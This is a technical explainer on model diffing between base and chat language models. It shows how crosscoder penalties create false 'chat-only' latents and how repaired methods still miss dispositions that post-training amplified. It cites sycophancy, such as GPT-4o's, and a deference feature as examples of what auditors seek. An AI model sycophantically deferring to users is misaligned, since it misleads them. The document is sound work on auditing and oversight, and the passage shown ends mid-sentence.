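# Why model diffing can miss a disposition that post-training amplified rather than created

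## Model diffing and three kinds of reweighting

Model diffing compares the internals or outputs of two related language models to find what training changed between them. Usually one is a base model, pretrained on a very large body of text, and the other is a chat model that a developer made from it to act as an assistant. Post-training is all the training in between. It includes supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates example answers, direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes preferred answers more probable than rejected ones, and reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model's own answers according to a score. Post-training uses far less computing power than pretraining, so its changes should be limited in scope. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) suggests that these changes may therefore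 be easier to understand than the whole model.

Safety researchers are interested in a model's dispositions, which are its tendencies to behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. They measure a disposition as a rate or a probability, such as how often a model gives in when a user insists on a wrong answer. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, point out that standard evaluations test only the dispositions their designers thought of. Comparing two models might turn up others. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) likens this to a programmer using a tool to review only the 50 changed lines in a million-line program, and to an encyclopedia editor checking only the new entries, because any new errors must be there. It suggests that such a tool might have flagged the sycophancy that appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o in April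 2025.

But an editor can also change an encyclopedia without adding an entry, for instance by moving an old article to the front page. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, allows for this by defining model diffing to cover both features that only one model has and differences in how the two models use shared features. Many diffing methods look for features that only one model has, so they may find little or nothing if post-training strengthened a disposition using features the base model already had.

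### Streams, heads, features and latents

A transformer, the usual kind of language model, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a long list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. This running list is the residual stream. Each layer reads it, computes something, and adds the result back:

h(after) = h(before) + attention output + MLP output

Attention heads move information between tokens. At each token, a head divides its attention among that token and the earlier ones, in shares that sum to 1, and brings in information from each in proportion to its share. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately, using units called neurons that typically become active when their input is high enough. The model's activations are the numbers it computes for a particular text. Its weights are the numbers it learns during training, and they stay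 the same from one text to the next.

Single neurons make poor units of explanation because one neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, and attention heads have the same problem (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Researchers therefore work with features, which are concepts that the model represents. Most work treats a feature as a direction in activation space, and the feature is more active the further the activation vector extends along that direction. This linear treatment works well for some concepts and badly for others.

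To find features without knowing them in advance, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It learns a large dictionary of directions D and rebuilds each activation h from a few of them at a time, by keeping this sum small:

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

Here z lists how active each dictionary entry, or latent, is. The left term penalizes bad reconstruction, and the right term penalizes using many latents. Latents are learned when the dictionary is trained, and they may or may not match features the model uses. A crosscoder is a similar dictionary trained on two models at once.

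### What there is to compare

A researcher with two models can subtract one set of weights from the other. *Watch the Weights* (2025) does this and then extracts the main directions of the difference (its singular vectors). The researcher can also run both models on the same text and compare their activations, either directly or after translating them into dictionary latents. Comparing attributions, which estimate how much each component or connection contributed to an output, can show differences in how the parts work together. Other methods use only the models' outputs. *Diff Mining* (2026) looks for tokens whose next-token scores rose in the fine-tuned model, and Kempf and colleagues have a language model read pairs of answers and describe how they differ.

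Researchers developed these approaches separately. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) note in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* that earlier researchers had tested weight, activation and output methods on different models with different metrics, so it was hard to tell which method worked best on what. There is also reason to expect the methods to give different results, as a small worked example shows.

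### Scaling, gating and routing

Post-training can strengthen a disposition by changing how the model uses an existing feature. We call this reweighting, and it takes three forms.

Scaling means that the model writes or reads an existing feature more strongly. Gating means that an existing mechanism switches on under different conditions. Routing means that information from an existing feature goes to a different place, often because an attention head attends to different tokens. All three leave the set of features unchanged. Creating a feature, by contrast, means that a direction now represents a concept that the base model did not represent.

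*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) uses "routing" more broadly than this report does. There it means the whole learned process that maps a detected concept to a way of responding, including gating. Frank infers routing when an intervention changes the response while the concept stays detectable. Real cases also mix kinds of reweighting. For example, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) describes post-training that changes both when and how strongly models use attention heads they already had.

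Now suppose that a feature *c* stands for "the user sounds sure of this answer", and that the behaviour of interest is agreeing with the user. The feature is active at 1 in both models. Let the log-odds of the behaviour (the logarithm of the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) be

log-odds = *w*·*c* − *θ*

where *w* is how strongly later layers read the feature and *θ* is a threshold. In the base model *w* = 2 and *θ* = 5. The log-odds are −3, and the model agrees about 5% of the time.

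Post-training might raise *w* to 6, which makes the log-odds 6 − 5 = 1 and the rate about 73%. It might instead leave *w* alone and lower *θ* to 1, which gives 2 − 1 = 1 and the same rate. Or the feature may be at an earlier token and affect the answer through an attention head. If *a* is the share of the head's attention on that token, the log-odds are 20·*a*·*c* − 5, and raising *a* from 0.1 to 0.3 increases the rate from 5% to 73%.

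For contrast, suppose post-training creates a feature *d* that adds 4 to the log-odds and is 0 in the base model and 1 in the chat model. The rate is again 73%. A user could not tell these four chat models apart on such prompts, but a researcher comparing their internals could distinguish some of them, depending on where in the models they looked.

| Change | At the layer holding *c* | At a later layer | In the weights | In the outputs |
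|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling: *w* from 2 to 6 | Nothing: *c* = 1 in both | The contribution of *c* grows from 2 to 6, in the same direction | Stronger weights where later layers read *c* | 5% to 73% |
| Gating: *θ* from 5 to 1 | Nothing | *c* still contributes 2, but the mechanism it feeds is more active | A lower threshold | 5% to 73%, and a rise even without *c* |
| Routing: *a* from 0.1 to 0.3 | Nothing at the token holding *c* | Three times as much of *c* arrives at the answer token | Changes in the head, or in earlier parts that steer its attention | 5% to 73% |
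| Creation: new feature *d* | *d* = 0 in the base model, 1 in the chat model, if the model writes *d* at this layer | A contribution with no counterpart in the base model | New weights that write and read *d* | 5% to 73% |

In the first three rows, a dictionary trained at the layer that holds *c* cannot detect a change, however good it is, because there is none at that layer. At a later layer there is a change, but it is an increase along an existing direction, so the comparison has to measure amounts rather than sort latents into "present" and "absent". The weights change in every row, but the weight difference also includes everything else post-training did, and a change from 2 to 6 does not identify the concept involved.

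Scaling does sometimes appear at the feature's own layer. If post-training had made earlier layers write *c* at 3 instead of 1, with *w* still at 2, the rate would again be 73%. A comparison of activation strength would show the tripling, but a search for new latents would still find nothing.

Prompts where *c* is 0 reveal a difference that the output column doesn't show. On these prompts, the base model agrees about 0.7% of the time. Scaling and routing don't change that rate, but lowering the threshold raises it to about 27%, because in this simple formula the threshold applies to every input.

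### Four measuring tools

Activation patching replaces an activation in one run with one from another run or model and measures how the output changes. In the scaling example, copying *c* from the chat model into the base model does nothing, since *c* is 1 in both. Copying the later activation, where the contribution is 6 in the chat model and 2 in the base model, takes the base model to 73%. The result can depend on the output of earlier layers, so *Same Targets, Different Computation* (2026) recommends testing the fine-tuned model's late layers on the earlier-layer state of both models.

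Steering adds a multiple of some direction to a model's activations while it runs. Adding 2 units of *c* to the base model gives 2·3 − 5 = 1, which matches the chat model's rate without changing any weights. This is good evidence that the base model already had the mechanism. It is weaker evidence about what post-training did, since the same steering would work whether training had changed *w*, *θ* or *a*. Barez and colleagues add that a steering direction can affect several features at once, so successful steering shows that the direction has an influence but doesn't establish the full mechanism.

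Attribution usually multiplies the change in a component's activation by the slope of the output with respect to it, which takes much less compute than patching every component in turn. The attribution to *c*, measured in log-odds against a reference run with *c* at 0, is 2 in the base model, 6 after scaling or routing, and still 2 after the threshold falls. Comparing attributions only at *c* would therefore miss the gating change, even though it increased the behaviour as much as scaling or routing did.

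KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, here the two models' next-token predictions. For distributions *p* and *q*, it is the sum of *p*·ln(*p*/*q*) over all possible tokens. *Beyond Patching* (2026) describes it as a typical measure of how much an intervention disturbed a model. If we treat agreement and disagreement as the only two outcomes, the divergence of the 73% model from the 5% model is about 1.66. That is large, but it occurs only on prompts where *c* is active. If *c* is active on one prompt in a thousand and scaling is the only change, the average over all prompts is about 0.0017, which is easy to overlook.

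### Between creating and amplifying

Creation and amplification are better seen as two ends of a range, although the table makes creation look like a separate category. Where a case falls depends partly on how sensitive the diffing method is. Suppose *c* had been active at 0.01 in the base model and at 1 in the chat model. Strictly speaking, post-training would have amplified it a hundredfold, but a dictionary with a limited number of active entries would probably discard the 0.01 as noise, so *c* would look like a new feature.

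The same thing happens with attributions. *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) keeps the connections that score above the 95th percentile in the model before fine-tuning and in the model after it, then examines which ones fine-tuning added or deleted. Under this rule, a connection that rises from the 94th percentile to the 96th counts as added. Barez and colleagues similarly warn that when a dictionary feature seems to be absent from the original model, that model may still have representations that could steer it towards the same behaviour.

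Theoretical results differ on whether post-training can create features or only rework existing ones. In the simplified model of *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), a feature with zero strength at the start of post-training stays at zero, so training can only rework features that are already there. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that, in a different small network, fine-tuning adds a neuron for a feature that pretraining never supplied and leaves the old features intact. Each result depends on its assumptions, and neither network is close to a full language model.

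In an influential early experiment, *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning gives a model new capabilities or only modulates old ones. They used models simple enough to check, either transformers compiled from a known program or small networks that learned to count letters in artificial strings. In one version, the model practiced counting almost only *a*s during pretraining and was then fine-tuned to count *b*s. The researchers planted a shortcut in the fine-tuning data by including one more *b* than *a* in each string, so the model could count *a*s as before and add one.

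At a low learning rate (a hundredth of the pretraining average), the model took the shortcut. Removing just 5 to 15 neurons made it count *a*s well again and lowered its performance on *b*s. A linear probe (a simple classifier fitted to the activations) could still recover the number of *a*s from the fine-tuned model. Jain and colleagues called the small added part a "wrapper" around the old capability. They found that when pretraining had included plenty of practice on *b*, fine-tuning essentially amplified the use of an ability the model already had.

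They also trained fine-tuned models back towards the original task. If the old capability was still there, it should return quickly. Models with plenty of earlier training on *b* could count *a*s again within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those with little such training took about 3,000. A comparison model that had never learned to count *a*s took 4,500 steps and needed a higher learning rate.

Jain and colleagues found a similar result in models that write simple English stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Before this retraining, two of the suppressed models wrote twists in 12% of their stories, as did a control model whose pretraining data contained no twists. After 300 steps, the suppressed models wrote twists in 69% and 81% of their stories, and the control did so in 44%.

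These were tiny models with narrow tasks, and at a learning rate ten times higher, fine-tuning did alter the underlying computation in some settings. Two years later, Minder and colleagues still wrote that conclusive evidence for the "shift and repurpose" view of fine-tuning was elusive. Jain and colleagues also knew which capability to look for, so they could target it with their probes and pruning. An auditor comparing a base model with a chat model usually doesn't know this, and so needs to know which comparisons can detect that training amplified an existing feature and which can detect only that it added a new one.

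## False chat-only features in a crosscoder of Gemma 2 2B

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder in a preliminary note, *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, to separate the features that two models share from those that only one of them has. They tried it on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Minder and colleagues then repeated the experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Most of the latents that their crosscoder marked as new in the chat model were also present in the base model, and the mistake came from the way a crosscoder learns.

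### One activation, two decoders

Both models read the same text, and the researcher records each model's residual stream at the same layer. For every token this gives two vectors, h(base) and h(chat). An encoder combines them into a single activation for each latent *j*:

f_j = ReLU( e_j(base)·h(base) + e_j(chat)·h(chat) + b_j )

The crosscoder learns the vectors e_j and the offset b_j. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a latent's activation is either zero or positive. The two models share this activation, so if latent *j* has an activation of 2 on some token, it has that value for both models.

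The models differ in the decoder. Each latent has one vector for rebuilding the base model's activations and another for rebuilding the chat model's:

ĥ(base) = Σ_j f_j·d_j(base) + offset

ĥ(chat) = Σ_j f_j·d_j(chat) + offset

Suppose a latent represents requests for medical advice, and its decoder vector has length (norm) 1 for the base model and 3 for the chat model. When the latent's activation is 2, it adds a vector of length 2 to the base reconstruction and one of length 6 to the chat reconstruction. A single latent can therefore represent scaling, by having a longer decoder vector for the chat model, but it cannot represent gating, because it cannot be on in one model and off in the other at the same token.

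Training adjusts all of these vectors to make the following sum small, on average, over many tokens:

‖h(base) − ĥ(base)‖² + ‖h(chat) − ĥ(chat)‖² + λ Σ_j f_j·( ‖d_j(base)‖ + ‖d_j(chat)‖ )

This is the SAE loss with a reconstruction term for each model. The last term, the L1 penalty, now weights each latent's activation by the sum of its two decoder norms.

### Reading novelty from decoder norms

If only the chat model has a concept, a base decoder vector for it does nothing useful, and the penalty should bring its norm down to zero. Lindsey and colleagues therefore compared the two norms of each latent. Minder and colleagues write the comparison as a relative norm difference:

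Δ = ½ · [ ( ‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖ ) / max( ‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖ ) + 1 ]

Δ is 1 if the base norm is zero, 0 if the chat norm is zero, and 0.5 if the norms are equal. Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if Δ is between 0 and 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is between 0.9 and 1.

These cut-offs are easier to judge as ratios. When the chat vector is the longer one, Δ equals 1 − *r*/2, where *r* is the base norm divided by the chat norm. A latent is chat-only if its base norm is at most a fifth of its chat norm, and shared if the shorter vector is at least four-fifths as long as the longer one. A concept that doubled in strength would have a Δ of 0.75 and get no label, while one that grew sixfold would count as chat-only even in a perfect crosscoder.

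Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' relative norms fell into three clear clusters, with 4,000 to 5,000 latents specific to each model. They took these model-specific latents to be features learned or forgotten during fine-tuning, although they could not immediately interpret most of them. They also found a few thousand shared latents whose two decoder vectors pointed in quite different directions, and suspected that the chat model was using an old concept in a new way.

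Minder and colleagues concluded that the clear separation between the three clusters, which could be taken as good evidence that some features are new, is largely a product of the loss. They described two ways in which the L1 penalty can give a latent a base norm of zero even when the base model has the concept. The first affects concepts that post-training scaled, and the second affects concepts that it gated differently.

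### Complete Shrinkage

Complete Shrinkage happens when both models have a concept but it contributes much less to the base model's activations. To see why, take one latent on one token and fix its activation at 1. (Nothing depends on this choice, since doubling the activation and halving both decoder vectors leaves the loss unchanged.) Let *a* be the strength of the concept in one model's activations and *d* the norm of that model's decoder vector, which points in the right direction. The part of the loss that depends on *d* is

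(a − d)² + λd

Its slope is −2(a − d) + λ, which is zero when d = a − λ/2. A norm cannot be negative, so for any concept weaker than λ/2 the best available value is zero:

d = max(0, a − λ/2)

The penalty reduces each decoder norm by λ/2, down to a minimum of zero. Suppose the concept has strength 0.3 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model, and λ is 0.8. The decoder norms are then 0 and 0.6, so Δ is 1 and the latent counts as chat-only. With the true strengths, Δ would be 0.85, which is outside the chat-only range. The concept is still present in the base model's activations at strength 0.3, but the crosscoder leaves it in the reconstruction error.

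This can mislead even when the base norm stays above zero. With λ at 0.4, the base norm is 0.1 and the chat norm is 0.8. A concept that grew to a little over three times its old strength then seems to have grown eightfold, and with a Δ of 0.94 it is still classified as chat-only.

These values of λ are only illustrative. Minder and colleagues also use the plain lengths of the reconstruction errors, while Lindsey and colleagues square them, which changes how weak a concept must be for a norm to reach zero. But as long as the rest of the reconstruction is imperfect, a norm will still reach zero if the concept is weak enough.

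Adding the two norms separately causes this error. An SAE trained on the two models' activations stacked into one long vector would instead have the penalty √(‖d(base)‖² + ‖d(chat)‖²). In the example with λ at 0.8, that penalty gives norms of about 0.19 and 0.62, which are both too small but keep the true ratio of 0.3. Lindsey and colleagues considered this version and thought it might be preferable where finding model-specific features doesn't matter. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up from Anthropic by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, states that summing the norms encourages exclusive features and that taking one norm over both models does not. The sum was therefore a deliberate choice to make new features stand out, but it also makes features that merely grew stand out in the same way.

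### Latent Decoupling

Latent Decoupling can happen when a concept has the same direction in both models but is active on different, overlapping sets of tokens. For example, a concept might be active at strength 1 on 100 tokens in both models, on another 50 in the chat model only, and on another 10 in the base model only. The clearest description uses a shared latent for the 100 tokens, a chat-only latent for the 50, and a base-only latent for the 10.

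Two latents can rebuild the same activations equally well. One is chat-only and active on all 150 of the chat model's tokens, and the other is base-only and active on all 110 of the base model's. With decoder norms of 1, and leaving out the factor λ, the penalties are

three latents: 100·(1 + 1) + 50 + 10 = 260

two latents: 150 + 110 = 260

The L1 loss does not favor the clearer description, and the two-latent version leaves a dictionary entry free for something else. But the chat-only latent in the two-latent version is misleading on 100 of the 150 tokens where it is active.

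In an appendix, Minder and colleagues consider the extreme case, in which both models use a concept on exactly the same tokens and post-training has changed nothing. A shared latent active at α adds α·(‖d(base)‖ + ‖d(chat)‖) to the penalty. A base-only latent and a chat-only twin, each active at α, add the same amount, α·‖d(base)‖ + α·‖d(chat)‖. The crosscoder can therefore represent the unchanged concept as one "lost" feature and one "new" feature at no extra penalty.

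Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found something similar in artificial data. They drew the features of two simulated models from a common pool and varied how often each feature was active in both models at once. Features that were rarely active in both at once came out as exclusive to one model, in similar numbers for each. This might explain why their comparisons of real models kept producing almost as many exclusive features for the base model as for the fine-tuned one. In their example, the base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, while the fine-tuned model has a similar one that also depends on the context of the user's prompt.

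Even the clearer, three-latent description includes a chat-only latent for a concept that the base model already has. That latent correctly reflects a gating change, since the concept is now active on 50 tokens where it was inactive in the base model. A chat-only label therefore does not by itself show that a concept is new.

### Latent scaling

Since a decoder norm of zero can mislead, Minder and colleagues went back to the activations. Their test, latent scaling, takes a latent's chat decoder vector *d* and finds the multiple of it, β, that best fits some target vectors *y* over many tokens. It minimizes

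Σ_i ‖ β·f(x_i)·d − y_i ‖²

This is an ordinary least-squares problem with one unknown, and its solution is

β = d·( Σ_i f(x_i)·y_i ) / ( ‖d‖² · Σ_i f(x_i)² )

The researcher computes β once with targets from the base model and once with those from the chat model, then takes the ratio ν = β(base)/β(chat). A ratio near 0 means the direction is present only in the chat model when the latent is active, and a ratio near 1 means it is about equally present in both.

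In the shrinkage example, *d* has norm 0.6 and the latent is active at 1. If the targets are the activations themselves, β is 0.6·0.3/0.36 = 0.5 for the base model and 0.6·1.0/0.36 ≈ 1.67 for the chat model. Their ratio is 0.3, the true ratio of the strengths, because the shrunken length of *d* scales both values by the same factor.

But a ratio of 0.3 could have another cause. Minder and colleagues show that if a concept is either present or absent, β equals its strength multiplied by the share of the latent's active tokens on which it is present. ν is therefore the same for a scaling change, in which the concept has 30% strength on all of those tokens, and a gating change, in which it has full strength on 30% of them.

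Minder and colleagues use two kinds of target to tell the crosscoder's two faults apart. For the **error ratio**, the target is a model's activation minus the contributions of every latent except the one under test, so it still contains whatever that latent should explain. In the shrinkage example, this target is 0.3 for the base model and 1.0 for the chat model, so the error ratio is 0.3. (Subtracting the latent's own contribution as well would reduce the chat target to 0.4 and give a misleading ratio of 0.75.) For the **reconstruction ratio**, the target is the crosscoder's full reconstruction, which is 0 for the base model and 0.6 for the chat model, so this ratio is 0.

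In the decoupling example, the base-only latent already accounts for the concept in the base model, so nothing remains for the chat-only latent to explain, and the error ratio is 0. The base reconstruction contains the concept on 100 of the chat-only latent's 150 tokens, so the reconstruction ratio is 0.67. A high error ratio therefore points to Complete Shrinkage, and a high reconstruction ratio points to Latent Decoupling.

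Minder and colleagues call a chat-only latent chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5. A looser limit for the reconstruction ratio makes sense because latents interact, and even a genuinely new one usually has a ratio above zero. The table below applies the norm labels and the test to concepts whose strength varies in the base model and is fixed at 1 in the chat model, with λ set to 0.8.

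| Strength in base model | What post-training did | Decoder norms (base, chat) | Δ | Label | Error ratio | Chat-specific? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Created it | 0, 0.6 | 1.00 | Chat-only | 0 | Yes |
| 0.1 | Amplified it tenfold | 0, 0.6 | 1.00 | Chat-only | 0.1 | Yes |
| 0.3 | Amplified it 3.3 times | 0, 0.6 | 1.00 | Chat-only | 0.3 | No |
| 0.5 | Doubled it | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.92 | Chat-only | 0.5 | No |
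| 0.8 | Raised it by a quarter | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.67 | None | 0.8 | No |
| 1.0 | Left it alone | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.50 | Shared | 1.0 | No |

The decoder norms are identical in the first three rows. Latent scaling distinguishes the 3.3-fold increase from the new concept, but the tenfold increase still counts as chat-specific. With a cut-off of 0.2, so will any concept that grew more than fivefold.

### Results on Gemma 2 2B

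Minder and colleagues trained their L1 crosscoder on layer 13 of the 26 layers in Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and chat logs. It had 73,728 latents, about 100 of them active on a typical token. They used decoder norms to classify 53,569 latents as shared, 1,437 as base-only and 3,176 as chat-only. About 15,500 latents fell outside all three categories, and a concept that grew by half would be among them if the penalty did not distort its norms. The chat model's activations were larger overall, which shifted the distribution of Δ towards the chat side.

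They then fitted the scaling factors on 50 million tokens. Of the 3,176 chat-only latents, 2,132 (67%) were false by a lenient standard, with a ratio above 0.6. Only 13 latents had both ratios below 0.2, and 201 had both below 0.4. The paper shows the number that pass the official test (0.2 for the error ratio and 0.5 for the reconstruction ratio) only as bars in a histogram. However, the latent with the 404th-lowest error ratio has a value of 0.197, so at most roughly 400 can pass, which means that at least about seven in eight of the supposedly chat-only latents fail.

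That 404th latent is interesting for safety researchers because it is active on sensitive ethical questions that call for a balanced answer. Its Δ of 0.96 is well inside the chat-only range. But its reconstruction ratio is 0.59, which means that when it is active, other latents already contribute much of the same direction to the base model's reconstruction.

Some chat-only latents did look specific to the chat model. One is active when the model has to reinterpret or clarify a request, another when the user wants information beyond the model's knowledge, and a third on questions about Gemma itself. All three have error ratios of about 0.05, yet they rank near the bottom of the chat-only group by Δ, between 2,598th and 3,143rd out of 3,176. Minder and colleagues chose these examples by hand, so the examples don't show how common the pattern is, but a test of the latents' effects on behaviour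 also suggests that Δ is a poor guide within this group.

For that test, they took the base model's activations at layer 13, swapped in the chat model's version of selected latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured the KL divergence from the real chat model's predictions. Over whole responses, the divergence was 0.282 with no latents swapped, 0.241 after swapping the half of the chat-only latents with the highest Δ, and 0.242 after swapping the half with the lowest Δ. Near the start of a response, where the two models differ most, the high-Δ half did worse (0.740, against 0.619 for the low-Δ half and 1.047 with nothing swapped). When they ranked the same latents by latent scaling, the top half lowered the divergence clearly more than the bottom half.

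Complete Shrinkage and Latent Decoupling both seem to have contributed to the false chat-only features. Error ratios reached about 0.5, which indicates Complete Shrinkage. The evidence for Latent Decoupling is that 18% of the chat-only latents had reconstruction ratios within the middle 95% of the range for shared latents.

Minder and colleagues also searched for twins and found 109 pairs in which a chat-only latent and a base-only latent pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.9 (1 means identical directions). In about 60% of these pairs, the twins were mostly active in different contexts, and in some pairs they were almost never strongly active together. These last pairs are probably the experiment's clearest sign of gating, since both models represent the concept in the same way but use it on different occasions. The 109 pairs involve only about 3% of the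 chat-only latents, but decoupling doesn't require an exact twin, because several base latents can together rebuild a concept.

β measures how much of a direction is present, which is not quite the same as measuring whether a concept is present. If the base model lacks a latent's concept but has another that points partly the same way and tends to occur on the same tokens, β(base) will still be above zero. Minder and colleagues confirmed that latents with higher ratios also improved the base model's reconstruction more, relative to the chat model's. This shows that the direction is present in the base model, but not that it means the same thing in both models. The exact proportion of false latents is therefore less certain than the finding that decoder norms greatly exaggerate how much is new.

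### Other models and narrower training

Minder and colleagues found the same problem in a smaller crosscoder that other researchers had trained on the same layer of the same two models. It had 16,384 latents, of which 265 were chat-only. Of these, 17.7% had reconstruction ratios in the range typical of shared latents, almost the same share as in Minder and colleagues' own crosscoder, and the error ratios were even higher.

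They also trained L1 crosscoders on four other pairs of models. Two pairs came from Meta's Llama 3 family. In the other two, both models had already been post-trained, and the later model had additional, narrower training.

| Models compared | Latents marked as new | With a ratio above 0.6 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 2,132 | 67% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 1,071 | 58% |
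| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 1,210 | 50% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical fine-tuning | 246 | 235 | 96% |
| A Qwen 1.5B reasoning model, before and after more RL | 59 | 58 | 98% |

The figure for Llama 3.1 8B is the least reliable. The same table lists 1,594 latents for this model with both ratios below 0.6. Together with the 1,210, that makes 2,804, which is more than 2,442, possibly because the two counts cover different sets of latents.

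The last two rows are closer to what a safety auditor is likely to face, such as comparing this month's version of an assistant with last month's. A short or narrow round of training probably creates few or no features, so nearly everything the crosscoder marks as new is false. The 59 latents in the RL comparison are a small sample from a single crosscoder, but an auditor who relied on decoder norms there would have listed all 59 as new features, when at most one was real.

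Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) dropped the L1 penalty in *Delta-Crosscoder* because of these two faults. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, note that many features flagged as model-specific correspond to shared concepts. They say this also happens in a variant that reserves some latents for each model in advance and so doesn't need to compare norms.

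### Where amplified features end up

Both faults can make a concept shared by the two models look exclusive to one of them. A base norm of zero is correct if the base model lacks the concept, but the L1 penalty can also produce a zero when post-training only strengthened the concept or made it active in more places. The penalty does not have the opposite effect of making a new concept look like an old one that was amplified. A concept that post-training only weakened can similarly look as if it had been removed. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) reports that most of the "chat-only" latents were present in both models, at different intensities.

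Suppose an auditor is worried about sycophancy, and a feature for deferring to the user has strength 0.3 in the base model and 1.0 in the chat model. An L1 crosscoder may well find the feature, but it will be one of about 3,000 latents marked as new, most of them hard to interpret. If the auditor notices it, they will naturally conclude that post-training introduced the tendency and that the base model and its pretraining data had nothing to do with it.

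Filtering out false chat-only latents can also remove the disposition an auditor is looking for. The deference feature has an error ratio of 0.3, so it fails the test for chat-specific latents, and an auditor who keeps only the latents that pass will discard it as an artifact. Post-training didn't create the feature, but it more than tripled its strength, which may be exactly the change the auditor wanted to find. The inverse of the ratio, 1/0.3, gives the size of the increase, so an auditor interested in amplified dispositions would do better to examine latents with intermediate ratios than to discard them. Other researchers have changed the dictionary itself, using crosscoders that replace the L1 penalty with a fixed budget of active latents (BatchTopK), crosscoders that allow a latent a different activation strength in each model (tied crosscoders), and SAEs trained on the difference between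 the two models' activations (diff-SAEs).

Gating is harder to detect from these ratios. In the decoupling example, suppose post-training had switched the concept on at 200 additional tokens instead of 50. The concept would then be on in the base model for 100 of the chat-only latent's 300 tokens, giving a reconstruction ratio of 0.33, and the latent would pass both parts of the test. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a new latent from an existing one that has changed when it activates.

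## Repaired crosscoders and dictionaries trained on activation differences

The L1 penalty caused both faults in the Gemma 2 2B crosscoder, so the natural repair is to train one without it. Minder and colleagues did this with BatchTopK, which limits how many latents can be active and does not penalize decoder norms. Their new crosscoder had almost no false chat-only latents, but it still could not separate a new concept from an old concept with new uses. That is the harder problem for anyone looking for an amplified disposition. Tied crosscoders and SAEs trained on activation differences handle it in other ways.

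### A budget of active latents

Training works through the text in batches of *n* tokens. For each token *i* and latent *j*, a BatchTopK crosscoder computes a score:

v_ij = f_j(x_i)·( ‖d_j(base)‖ + ‖d_j(chat)‖ )

A BatchTopK crosscoder keeps the *n*·*k* highest scores in a batch of *n* tokens and sets every other activation to zero. Tokens therefore have *k* active latents on average, but a complicated token can have more and a simple one fewer. The loss consists of the reconstruction errors for the two models and a small term that revives latents that have stopped activating.

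This rule gives better results on both earlier examples. With no penalty on the norms, the best decoder norm equals the true strength. In the shrinkage example, the norms are then 0.3 and 1.0, so the latent no longer counts as chat-only.

In the decoupling example, the clear description with three latents needs one active latent per token, or 100 + 50 + 10 = 160 activations in total. The misleading description with two latents needs 260, because both latents have to be active on the 100 common tokens. Unlike the L1 penalty, a budget of active latents therefore favors the clear description, as long as the dictionary has room for the third latent.

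On Gemma 2 2B, the BatchTopK crosscoder marked 134 latents as chat-only, compared with 3,176 for the L1 crosscoder. Only one of the 134 had a ratio above 0.6. The share of latents falsely marked as chat-only was 12% for Llama 3.2 1B and 13% for Llama 3.1 8B. The BatchTopK crosscoder also found more genuine chat-only latents, with 301 having both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 in the L1 crosscoder. Only 134 latents had a Δ of 0.9 or more, so the usual cut-off on decoder norms still missed more than half of those 301.

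The BatchTopK crosscoder marked nothing as new for the two pairs with narrower training. This is more accurate than the L1 crosscoder's lists, in which nearly every entry was false. But an auditor who asks only what is new gets an empty list for a model that had been through a long additional period of RL. The same crosscoder had 127 latents with ratios below 0.8, meaning the concepts became at least a quarter stronger or more widespread. Some of these may be noise, but any disposition that RL amplified is more likely to be among them than on the empty list. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) describes a similar distribution in its crosscoders. After both SFT and RL, most latents had about equal norms in the two models, and the number of latents fell roughly exponentially towards either extreme.

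The chat-only latents that BatchTopK found on Gemma are mostly easy to interpret. One responds to the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas but not to the claim that it is in Paris, and seems to represent the user saying something false. Another is much more active on "When were you scared?" than on "When are people scared?" But a model pretrained on much of the web may well already represent falsehood or fear. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) give the same caveat about their own results, saying that a feature exclusive to one model is a representation the other model lacks, but that the other model may still have the concept.

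A concept that the base model already uses can pass every test for a new one. In the three-latent description, the chat-only latent covers only tokens on which the base model doesn't use the concept, so both of its latent scaling ratios are 0, the values for a perfectly chat-specific latent. BatchTopK does not remove this limitation, which Minder and colleagues call significant.

### How much of the behaviour the latents carry

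A latent can be specific to the chat model without affecting what the model does. Minder and colleagues' patching test, which they ran on 512 chat exchanges, checks for such effects. For a chosen set of latents *S*, the mixed activation at layer 13 is

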